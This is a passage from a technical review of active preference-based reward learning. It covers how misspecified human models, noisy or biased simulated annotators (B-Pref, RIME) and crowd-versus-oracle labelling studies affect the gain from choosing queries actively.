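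This example favours random selection by design. If the owner leaned towards the wide path by 10 points in both kinds of query, the net error would be 0.1 for both learners. If the lean were 20 points with the vase and zero with the clock, a learner that asked 90% clock queries would have a net error of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for random selection. The formula does not determine which of these cases is most common.

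Active selection can also protect against bias. Du and colleagues show that the shift in the fitted weights equals the net error divided by how precisely the answers determine the weights. (With several weights, this means multiplying by the inverse of a matrix.) Suppose again that the true weight is 1 and the annotator picks the better option 5 percentage points too often. The learned weight is 1.30 if X is 2, as in query A, and 2.02 if X is 0.2, as in query B. Query A has the higher information gain, so selecting by information gain would give the smaller error here.

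Bias harms active selection more than random selection only if the errors are sufficiently larger, or more one-sided, on the queries that active selection chooses. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: when the model is wrong, information gain can favour questions that look very informative but are not.

Du and colleagues point out that a correction based on checking the annotator against trusted answers on a random sample is valid for the mix of queries in that sample but may fail for the mix that active selection produces. They instead estimate the annotator's errors together with the reward and choose queries that make it possible to distinguish the two. They tested this method with AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers.

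### How sensitive the learned reward is

Several theoretical results describe how much a wrong model of the person can distort the learned reward. They concern learning from demonstrations and involve no query selection, so they are only indirect evidence of how a wrong model affects the active gain.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. The squared error in the reward learned from these demonstrations is still more than half the largest possible. This demonstrator is highly artificial, because they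 differ from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

The positive result needs an extra assumption, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, when an action becomes less likely as some reward weight increases, it must not become more likely again as the weight increases further. In that case

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

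where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the weights move away from their best values. Halving the error in the model thus halves the bound.

Their experiments are consistent with this. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning. Small errors in the learner's model of these people led to small errors in the learned reward. They also trained a program to imitate the pooled play of ten real people. The learned reward steadily improved as the learner's model moved from a near-optimal player towards this imitation.

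The bound averages divergence over the situations the demonstrator encounters. A learner that chooses its own queries decides which situations enter that average. It might raise c by asking informative questions, but it might also raise the average divergence by asking about situations where its model is worst. The formula from Du and colleagues has the same trade-off, and Hong and colleagues do not test which effect is larger.

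*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know a simulated person's type of irrationality with learners that always assume a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while a model of a perfectly optimal person is robust to none. Neither paper studies active queries, but both suggest that a learner should allow for human mistakes even if it gets their form slightly wrong.

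### Being wrong about the options a person considered

The learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

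The simulations used four grid worlds with lava and a goal. The person gave the best demonstration among the options they considered, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of options. Regret here means the reward lost relative to a robot that knew the correct set, so it can be negative.

| Options the robot assumes | Is the best option one the person considered? | Average regret |
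|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and more | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different ones | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues explain this with a proof that the expected regret is zero if the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur either way round. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, in which case the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Even there, the median regret was zero, and a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for the average.

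This problem mostly disappears for comparisons, because the robot shows the person both options. It could return when an active learner chooses between kinds of feedback, as in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues. Demonstrations can look very informative to the learner because the person seems to have rejected thousands of alternatives. If the person considered only three, the learner will overrate demonstrations and ask for too many of them. Freedman and colleagues did not test this and leave active learning to future work.

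### Active against random selection under a wrong model

Two simulation studies measure the active gain directly when the learner's model is wrong. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated people who accepted or refused gambles. Each of the 200 gambles could win or lose money, and refusing one changed nothing. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its actual probability. It chose 100 gambles either by information gain or at random, and Sloman and colleagues then scored its predictions on all 200.

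Active selection learned faster than random selection when the simulated people did follow expected utility theory, though both methods ended up about equally good. It did systematically worse than random selection when the people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better because it allows for distorted probabilities and a dislike of losses. The gap tended to be larger the further the noise model was from the truth.

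This is consistent with both the reweighting formula and the earlier point that a wrong model fitted to unusual queries may predict the rest of the pool badly.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) found more mixed results. Simulated people compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, described by 3 to 15 features. The learner assumed that people judge cases by a weighted sum of these features. It chose 5 to 50 comparisons at random, by information gain, or by closeness to its current decision boundary. Keswani and colleagues then tested it on 1,000 further comparisons.

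When the simulated people used if-then rules instead of a weighted sum and there were many features, information gain was marginally better than random selection after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active methods were similar to random selection or worse. When people used features that the learner could not see, the advantage of active selection shrank as the number of hidden features grew. With only a few interactions between features, both active methods could still beat random selection.

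The results for noise are the most useful ones here, because Keswani and colleagues compare two kinds:

| Noise in the simulated answers | Information gain against random selection |
|---|---|
| Added to the difference in value between the two cases | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Added to the person's weights, afresh for each query | About the same, for almost any amount of noise |

A short calculation suggests why. Noise of the first kind is equally large for every query, so the person still answers reliably when the two cases differ greatly in value, and active selection can look for such queries. With noise of the second kind, the person's weights vary, and the effect of this variation grows in proportion to the distance between the two cases. Making the cases more different therefore increases the noise as much as the difference in value, so there are fewer reliable queries to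 find.

So a noisy annotator does not in itself reduce the active gain. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, noise made every method need more queries but increased the relative advantage of active querying. *MORAL* (2022), which learns how to weigh several objectives, did slightly better with active queries and an annotator who answered at random 30% of the time than with random queries and no noise. However, the random baseline in that experiment was weak, since it did worse with 50 queries than with 25.

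Assuming more noise than expected can protect a learner, and in the gamble experiment it reduced the harm from active selection. Sloman and colleagues looked into the reason in a simpler setting, where the learner fitted a straight line to data from a curve. Active selection again did worse than random selection, and assuming ten times as much noise removed the difference. They then repeated the test with the larger assumed noise but kept the queries chosen under the smaller one, and the improvement was nearly the same. In that setting, at least, the improvement came almost entirely from giving the answers less weight rather than from choosing different queries.

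*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead changes how queries are chosen. It scores each query by the information it would give in the worst case, among all ways of answering within a chosen distance of the assumed model. If that distance is zero, the score is ordinary information gain, but with no limit every query scores zero, because the answers might have nothing to do with the reward. Assuming more noise involves a similar compromise, as Sloman and colleagues acknowledge, because the learner draws weaker conclusions from each answer and so loses some of the reduction in queries that active selection is meant to provide.

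## Tests with deliberately faulty simulated annotators

Experimenters can also program simulated annotators to make particular kinds of mistakes. The best-known example, from the B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues, is a single program with several adjustable faults. Several later papers reuse it, but most measure overall performance instead of the active gain.

### How the B-Pref annotator answers

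The program receives two clips of an agent's behaviour, together with the true reward at every time step. Clips last 50 steps in walking tasks and 25 in robot-arm tasks. The program then goes through four steps:

1. **Skip.** It adds up the true reward in each clip. If even the better clip's total is below a threshold, δ_skip, it gives no answer and the learner discards the query.
2. **Tie.** If the totals differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal, it answers "equally good", which the learner records as half a vote for each clip.
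3. **Choice.** Otherwise it picks a clip with Boltzmann probabilities and rationality coefficient β. For this step it recalculates the totals, multiplying the reward at step t of an H-step clip by γ^(H−t).
4. **Mistake.** With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

The parameter γ controls how short-sighted the annotator is. At γ = 1, all time steps count equally. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip account for 65% of the weight, and the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last, so the annotator mostly judges how the clip ends. The skip and tie rules don't use γ, so a short-sighted annotator would still recognise ties as if every time step counted equally.

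Tasks differ in the scale of their rewards, so no fixed threshold would suit them all. Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average clip. If it earns 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, a 50-step clip is worth 25 points on average and both thresholds are 2.5. The thresholds rise as the agent improves.

The benchmark has six standard settings, each with at most one fault:

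| Setting | β | γ | ε | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | None |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | Boltzmann noise |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | Declines to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | Declares near-ties equal |
| Myopic | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

(The paper's appendix prints ε = 0 for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

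The learner fits a Bradley-Terry model, so Stoc matches its assumptions better than the Oracle does. The random reversals in Mistake do not fit those assumptions and, according to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), produce answers "that no reward function can explain".

### Results with each annotator

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. In PEBBLE, the agent explores by itself before the first query and reuses its old experience throughout training. Both methods used disagreement sampling, and each was run ten times per setting.

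The learners did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal annotators, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the learner treat every answer as slightly uncertain, hardly helped with Mistake.

On Quadruped, where the agent controls a four-legged body, the Skip and Equal annotators were more useful than the Oracle. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with four of the settings and published the averages:

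| Setting | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Hammer (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 48% |

The Oracle did worse than Equal and Skip on all three tasks. The averages come from only five runs each and vary widely (the Oracle's standard deviation on Quadruped was 194), so the exact gaps are unreliable. The Oracle probably did worse because it must pick a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, which leads the learner to fit a reward difference that barely exists. The noiseless oracle is therefore not an upper limit on how helpful an annotator can be.

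### Which queries were worth choosing

Lee and colleagues also compared random selection, which they call uniform sampling, with schemes that draw a larger random batch of pairs and keep part of it. These included disagreement sampling, which picks the pairs on which three reward networks disagree most, and entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with the highest predictive entropy. Coverage-based sampling picks pairs that are spread as widely as possible over the behaviour in the batch. Two hybrid schemes first filter the batch by disagreement or entropy, then apply coverage-based sampling to the remaining pairs.

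This comparison used PEBBLE on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy sampling beat the other schemes. Coverage-based sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

Lee and colleagues report the benchmark results for each annotator only as plots, without a table of numbers, and don't discuss whether the active gain differed between annotators. The benchmark could otherwise have shown how each fault changes that gain.

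Lee and colleagues report that, with the Equal annotator, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to higher returns for the agent. They expect this is because uncertain queries give the reward model more information. The Equal annotator also suits these schemes unusually well. Entropy sampling looks for pairs that the learner predicts will be close, and this annotator reliably reports when they are, whereas a Stoc annotator would answer almost at random on the same pairs.

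One task and one learning method are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result has been influential. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement sampling in every experiment because it did best in B-Pref. Cheng and colleagues also use it for every preference-based method they test. Neither set of experiments includes a random baseline, so neither can measure the gain from active selection.

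*LEMUR* (2026), a more recent and less favourable comparison, reports only a modest gain from entropy sampling, even though the learner could choose from ten times as many pairs as it needed. Uniform sampling achieved most of the possible return, and the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered much more than the choice of clips.

### Why a uniform flip rate is a mild fault for active selection

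Random reversals can badly damage the learned reward, but they treat all queries alike. If an annotator would pick the first option with probability p and then reverses a fraction ε of its answers, the learner sees the first option chosen with probability

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

At ε = 0.1, every preference probability moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. None crosses 50%, so the simulated annotator is still more likely to choose the better option in every query.

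In the household robot example, the paths in query A differ by 2 and those in query B by 0.2. With β = 1, reversing 10% of the answers has this effect:

| | No reversals | 10% reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Information from query A | 0.47 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Information from query B | 0.007 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Active gain on the first query, if half the pool resembles A and half B | 0.23 bits | 0.14 bits |

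All the values fall by roughly 40%. Query A is still a much better question, so the robot still chooses it and active selection keeps its relative advantage, though both versions of the learner need more answers.

Errors that depend on the query can affect active and random learners differently. Suppose an annotator gets 40% of answers wrong on a difficult quarter of the pool and none wrong elsewhere. A random learner still receives 10% wrong answers, the average over the pool, but an active learner that asks only about the difficult quarter receives 40%. If it can't predict the answers in advance, each one provides at most 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits if the reversals were uniform across the pool. An active learner whose acquisition function avoids the difficult quarter receives no wrong answers. As with systematic bias, the harm depends on whether the errors fall on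 the queries that the learner tends to select.

*PB²* (2025) uses a simulated annotator that becomes inconsistent when two behaviours are too similar. It reports that learning was more robust when queries compared behaviours that were easier to distinguish.

### A direct test from classification

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, measured the active gain under both kinds of noise, though for ordinary classification rather than reward learning. The learner started with 20 correct labels and collected 100 more, either for random items or for those closest to its decision boundary. One noise process flipped all labels at the same rate, while the other had the same average rate but made more errors on difficult items, with difficulty measured by a separate reference model. Uy ran each condition 100 times on three datasets.

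| Dataset | Active gain with correct labels (percentage points) | Extra reduction when errors fell on difficult items |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1.77 | 0.84 to 1.26 points, at six of eight noise rates |
| Banknotes | 1.45 | None detected |
| Telescope signals | 1.09 | None detected |

The extra reduction on the tumour data is large, about 50% to 70% of the original gain, but the average active gain there stayed above zero at all noise rates up to 30%. The other two datasets did not show the extra reduction.

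Uy also tested whether errors on difficult items do more harm than the same number of errors elsewhere. A control condition used uniform noise at a rate that gave the active learner about as many wrong labels as before. Errors on difficult items were not reliably more harmful in any dataset, and on the telescope data they were less harmful at two noise rates. This suggests that the number of wrong labels an active learner collects may matter more than which items they fall on.

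These results probably understate how bad query-dependent noise can get. Uy kept the chance of an error below 45% for every item, so the correct label was always the more likely one. If an annotator is usually wrong about some pairs, collecting more answers about them makes the learner more confident in the wrong preference.

### Filtering out wrong answers

RIME, introduced by Cheng and colleagues, tries to detect wrong answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so RIME treats an answer as suspect if it contradicts a confident prediction by the reward model. It measures how surprising an answer is by −ln(q), where q is the probability the reward model gave to that answer.

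Cheng and colleagues derive a threshold for surprise. If the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%, it gives every wrong answer at most 10%, so a wrong answer has a surprise of at least 2.3. RIME keeps answers whose surprise is below a threshold of this kind. It adds a margin to the threshold to avoid rejecting unfamiliar behaviour too early, and shrinks that margin during training. It reverses an answer if its surprise exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand, and ignores answers in between. RIME also trains the reward model before the first query to give the filter a better starting point.

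With 30% of answers reversed at random, RIME did much better than PEBBLE:

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 125 | 301 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 22% | 80% |
| Hammer (success rate) | 9% | 59% |

This robustness still depends on having enough answers. On Walker, RIME's return at the same error rate fell from 741 to 493 when the budget dropped from 1,000 queries to 500. Three other methods designed to learn from fewer answers did worse than PEBBLE on average when answers contained errors. Cheng and colleagues conclude that pursuing efficiency makes methods depend too much on feedback quality.

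The filter can catch mistakes on queries where the reward model is confident, but it also offers little protection on the uncertain queries that entropy sampling selects. If the reward model predicts 50% for each option, either answer has a surprise of only 0.69. This is well below 2.3, so RIME would accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

### Errors that depend on what the annotator sees

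*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with *feature-dependent noise*, in which the chance of a wrong answer depends on the two clips. In one version, the annotator makes more mistakes when the clips are similar. In another, the mistakes depend on how much the forces in the robot's joints differ.

*Margin-dependent noise* is the version most relevant to active selection. It reverses the answers on the pairs whose rewards the learner's current model predicts to be closest. Entropy sampling ranks pairs in exactly the same way, so the errors fall on the queries it would select first. The affected pairs also change as the model is updated. This makes the noise a severe test but an odd model of a person, who cannot see the learner's predictions.

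The table gives RIME's average return under uniform noise and margin-dependent noise at the same error rate:

| Task | Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Uniform | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| | Margin-dependent | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Quadruped | Uniform | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| | Margin-dependent | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |
| Walker | Uniform | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
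| | Margin-dependent | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

Margin-dependent noise almost stopped learning on HalfCheetah, but on Walker it usually did less harm than uniform noise. The effects of the other kinds of noise varied just as much between tasks. Across eight kinds of noise and the four error rates, the average return was lower than with uniform noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and only 11 of 32 on Walker. Across the three tasks, it was lower in 83% of comparisons at a 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Each average came from only five runs, so many of the individual comparisons could have gone the other way.

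Li and colleagues used knowledge of the correct answers to design one kind of noise to get past RIME's filter. The results were mixed, and on Walker this noise did less damage than uniform noise at all four error rates.

Mistakes between similar clips often do little harm, because choosing the wrong one loses little reward. Li and colleagues saw this when a small AI model supplied the answers for a pole-balancing task. The model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images, yet the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when uniform noise produced the same error rate. With two larger models, which made fewer mistakes, uniform noise did less harm than the models' own errors, although those results come from single runs.

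Li and colleagues also report that RIME often lost to methods with no filter. Among four methods, it failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped.

Information about the kind of error helped more reliably. In a test on Walker, the learner was given the expected number of mistakes and told that they happened mainly on similar clips. Leaving out the most suspect answers then consistently outperformed RIME. An active learner with the same information could avoid asking about such clips, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They also did not compare active with random selection under any of their noise types, so their results show how easily a learner can fail but not how much of the gain from active selection survives.

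### How the faults compare with people's

These tests can expose a fragile method. If a method breaks down when one answer in ten is wrong, there is little reason to trust it with careless annotators. Passing all six B-Pref settings is weaker evidence of how a method will perform with real annotators, because Lee and colleagues chose the parameters themselves instead of fitting them to people's answers. They also varied one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that no single fault may model a person exactly. A real annotator could be short-sighted, careless and unsure about close pairs all at once. The program can combine these faults, but the six standard settings do not.

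Cheng and colleagues argue that a method that works with several simulated annotators is more likely to work with people, but they also call for noise models closer to human behaviour. In their small test with people, five students with no background in robotics answered 100 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, four times the error rate in the Mistake setting. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

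In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RIME learned very little on Walker with 40% uniform noise. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the students' errors may have been less damaging than random reversals. Some may not have been errors, since a student and an expert can disagree about what makes a good backflip.

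## How people's answers differ from simulated ones

The backflip test suggests that a robot can learn from people who often disagree with an expert reward function. The rate of disagreement is therefore not enough to judge whether a simulated annotator is a good substitute for people. It also matters which queries they disagree on and how much the disagreements worsen the learned reward.

### A crowd and an oracle on the same tasks

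In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared a large crowd with a noiseless oracle. The agent had to learn to make a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk or run, each as a separate task.

Metcalf and colleagues collected answers in ten rounds between training steps 10,000 and 190,000, then continued training the agent up to step 500,000. In each round, the learner picked 200 pairs of clips by disagreement sampling, and 50 people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped the pairs that most people couldn't judge, at most 27 in a round, and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

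The oracle used the benchmark's reward function and labeled two clips a tie only if they had exactly the same total reward. The table shows each agent's return as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned at the same point in training.

| Training steps | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
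| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on people's labels and agents trained on the oracle's labels performed almost the same until the last round of feedback. After that, the oracle's agents did better on every task, and much better at standing. Neither group was receiving new labels by then, so their reward functions no longer changed. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the reward learned from people generalised less well to behaviour close to the target.

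They also looked at the first round separately. The agent had no information about its task at that point, so people and the oracle could judge the same pairs for all three tasks. Each agent then trained for another 20,000 steps.

| Task | Pairs with the same label from people and oracle | Score with people's labels | Score with the oracle's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
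| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

People's labels gave better results than the oracle's on all three tasks. People and the oracle agreed least on the running task, but agents trained on their labels scored almost the same. Similar performance therefore doesn't require close agreement on labels.

This early lead should be treated with caution, because a score near 1 for running probably means only that no agent, including the one trained on the true reward, had learned to run yet. The lead also didn't last, since the scores over the first 190,000 steps as a whole are level.

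### Ties, and agreement between people

People agreed with the oracle on 58% of the running pairs, but they may have chosen the worse clip in fewer than 42%. The oracle never declared a tie in the first round, so every tie from the crowd counted as a disagreement. If a fifth of the crowd's labels had been ties, for example, people would have agreed with the oracle on 58 of every 80 pairs in which they chose a clip, or 73%.

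Metcalf and colleagues think ties explain the crowd's early lead. Early in training the walker moves almost at random, and for most pairs the crowd had only a weak preference. The oracle still picked a winner, however small the difference. This fits the B-Pref results, where an annotator that declared near-ties equal was more useful than the noiseless oracle. Metcalf and colleagues did not test the explanation by letting their oracle declare near-ties equal.

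They measured agreement between people with Fleiss' κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Over the ten rounds, κ rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two people would agree 30% of the time by chance, this is a rise from agreeing 37% of the time to agreeing 62% of the time.

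People agreed more with each other in the later rounds, just before their agents fell behind the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues take the growing agreement as a sign that the comparisons became easier, but they also argue that people find it hard to guide an agent whose behaviour is already close to the target. The second explanation fits walking and running better, because ties were still about as common as preferences in the last round.

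This explanation fits the standing task less well. Ties on that task became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round people agreed strongly on most pairs. Yet standing had the lowest agreement with the oracle over all of training, and the largest final gap. If people had simply made independent mistakes, a majority vote of 50 people would have removed most of them. The crowd seems more likely to have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the benchmark's.

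According to *Residual Reward Models*, the standing part of the benchmark's reward for the walking task gives three quarters of the weight to the height of the torso and one quarter to how upright it is. A person could not work out those weights by watching clips.

Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the oracle's reward function. An agent that stood exactly as the crowd wanted would still lose points if the benchmark defined standing differently, so part of the gap in final scores may come from the scoring method.

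### Keeping only the clear cases

If people's disagreements were mostly noise, a learner should do better when trained only on the pairs people agree on. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the first round of answers by training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 100 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
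| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results, as expected. But those with the highest agreement did worse than a random selection on two tasks and about the same on the third. This may be because obvious comparisons add little to what the reward model already predicts, while less obvious ones, including ties, help it learn which differences don't matter.

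The test did not cleanly separate high-agreement pairs from low-agreement ones. Only about 30 pairs reached moderate agreement, so most of the "highest agreement" group was still quite unclear. After the unusable pairs were removed, the top and bottom groups shared 27 pairs. Still, the result is a warning for methods that look for questions people can answer easily, because those questions are not always informative.

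### What the comparison cannot show

A majority vote of 50 people is far more reliable than one person's answer. If each person independently picks the better of two clips with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 92% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss. A Boltzmann-rational annotator would need a β about six times as high to go from 60% to 92% on the same pair. Most active learners get only one person's answer per query, so their labels would be much noisier than those in this study.

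The ten runs in each condition also used different subsets of the same crowd's answers, so they show how sensitive the results are to the choice of pairs, but not how much the results would change with other people.

The study's learner always chose its queries by disagreement sampling, whether people or the oracle answered, and there was no version with random queries. The results therefore help validate the oracle's labels, but they don't show whether an active gain measured with the oracle would also occur with people.

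### Crowd labels in games and driving

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), which Metcalf and colleagues cite, introduced preference learning with deep neural networks and had already compared human and synthetic labels. Its results suggested that how well human labels perform relative to synthetic ones depends on the task, but the paper did not investigate why.

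Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a much wider range of tasks in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 people with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, and gave them task descriptions and five worked examples by experts. They also discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on queries with known expert answers. In a driving task, the examples and the filter together raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The labels should therefore be closer to the experts' than an ordinary crowd's would be.

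For each task, Yuan and colleagues learned one reward function from the crowd's labels and another from a script that applied the true reward. They then trained agents on existing recordings of behaviour. In five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons each, the agents got these average scores:

| Game | Crowd labels | Scripted labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 64.5 | 62.4 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 33.5 | 3.0 | 79.9 |
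| Enduro | 191.5 | 189.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.6 | 18.5 | 14.5 |
| Qbert | 11,302 | 8,171 | 11,013 |

The crowd's labels did better than simulated ones in every game, but only the differences in Breakout and Qbert are larger than the variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people noticed details that the game's score does not capture well.

Across three driving scenarios, agents trained on the crowd's labels had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 63% for agents trained on scripted labels. Agents trained on a hand-designed reward with eight terms, including a 40-point penalty for collisions, reached 70%. Nearly all of the difference between crowd and scripted labels came from two scenarios, and it was largest in a left turn across a junction (70% against 52%). In one recorded left turn, the agent trained on the hand-designed reward hit a slow car ahead, while the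 one trained on the crowd's labels stopped and waited.

In these results, scripted labels seem worse than people's, not better as one might expect. A noiseless oracle is limited by its reward function, and for driving, even a carefully designed function apparently missed something that untrained people could see.

The main comparisons by Yuan and colleagues vary the source of the labels, not the choice of queries, so they do not measure the active gain either. Yuan and colleagues tested query selection only in a small side experiment.

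### Smaller studies since 2025

In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it, as a guide for close cases. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The paper gives no overall rate for such choices. Volunteers might well have made them more often if the totals had been hidden.

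Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate single clips instead of comparing two. The participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The usual simulated annotator would have rated such clips alike. Even so, agents trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

Most of these eight people had a background in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. They read instructions that ranked typical behaviours from worst to best, and could skip any clip they were unsure about. All of this would tend to bring their ratings closer to the simulated ones.

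Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, compared the preferences given by human and simulated teachers, and the agents' resulting behaviour. They note that unsolved real-world problems have no simulated teacher. Each of the 18 people in the study took part in only one condition, and with so few per condition, the study could detect only large differences.

### Judging progress instead of adding up reward

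One explanation for these differences is that people don't add up the reward in a clip, whereas simulated annotators and the learner's model usually do. A person watching a robot drive towards its goal may like what they see before the robot has earned any reward.

The *regret model*, which Knox and colleagues describe in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2024), captures this by scoring the quality of each action. It uses the *advantage* of an action:

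A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the total future reward from situation s if the agent acts perfectly, and Q*(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and acts perfectly afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The formula for the probability of preferring a clip is the same as before, except that it sums advantages instead of rewards.

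Suppose the household robot is carrying a plate and loses 1 point per second until it reaches the sink, 10 seconds away. One clip shows it driving straight towards the sink for 5 seconds, and another shows it driving directly away.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the sink | −5 | 0 |
| Away from the sink | −5 | −10 |

The second clip has a summed advantage of −10 because the robot wasted 5 seconds and needs another 5 to get back to where it started. An annotator who adds up rewards would be equally likely to pick either clip, while one who follows the regret model with β = 1 would almost always pick the first.

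This difference can mislead an active learner. Suppose the robot does not know whether plates belong in the sink or in a cupboard 10 seconds away in the opposite direction. It considers asking its owner to compare a clip of it driving towards the sink with one of it driving towards the cupboard. Both clips have a total reward of −5 under either hypothesis, so the learner calculates an information gain of zero and never asks. If the owner follows the regret model, the answer would have shown where the plates belong. A random learner would sometimes ask, but would learn nothing from the reply if it used the same model of the owner. A more flexible reward model could use the reply by giving higher rewards to positions near the sink.

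People may also give some moments more weight than others. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, cite psychological research on the *peak-end rule*, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one clip earns 1 point a second for five seconds, for a total of 5, and another earns nothing for four seconds and then 4 points, for a total of 4. Someone who judged each clip by the average of its peak and its end would prefer the second, which scores 4 compared with 1 for the first. The short-sighted annotator in B-Pref reproduces the effect of the end but not of the peak.

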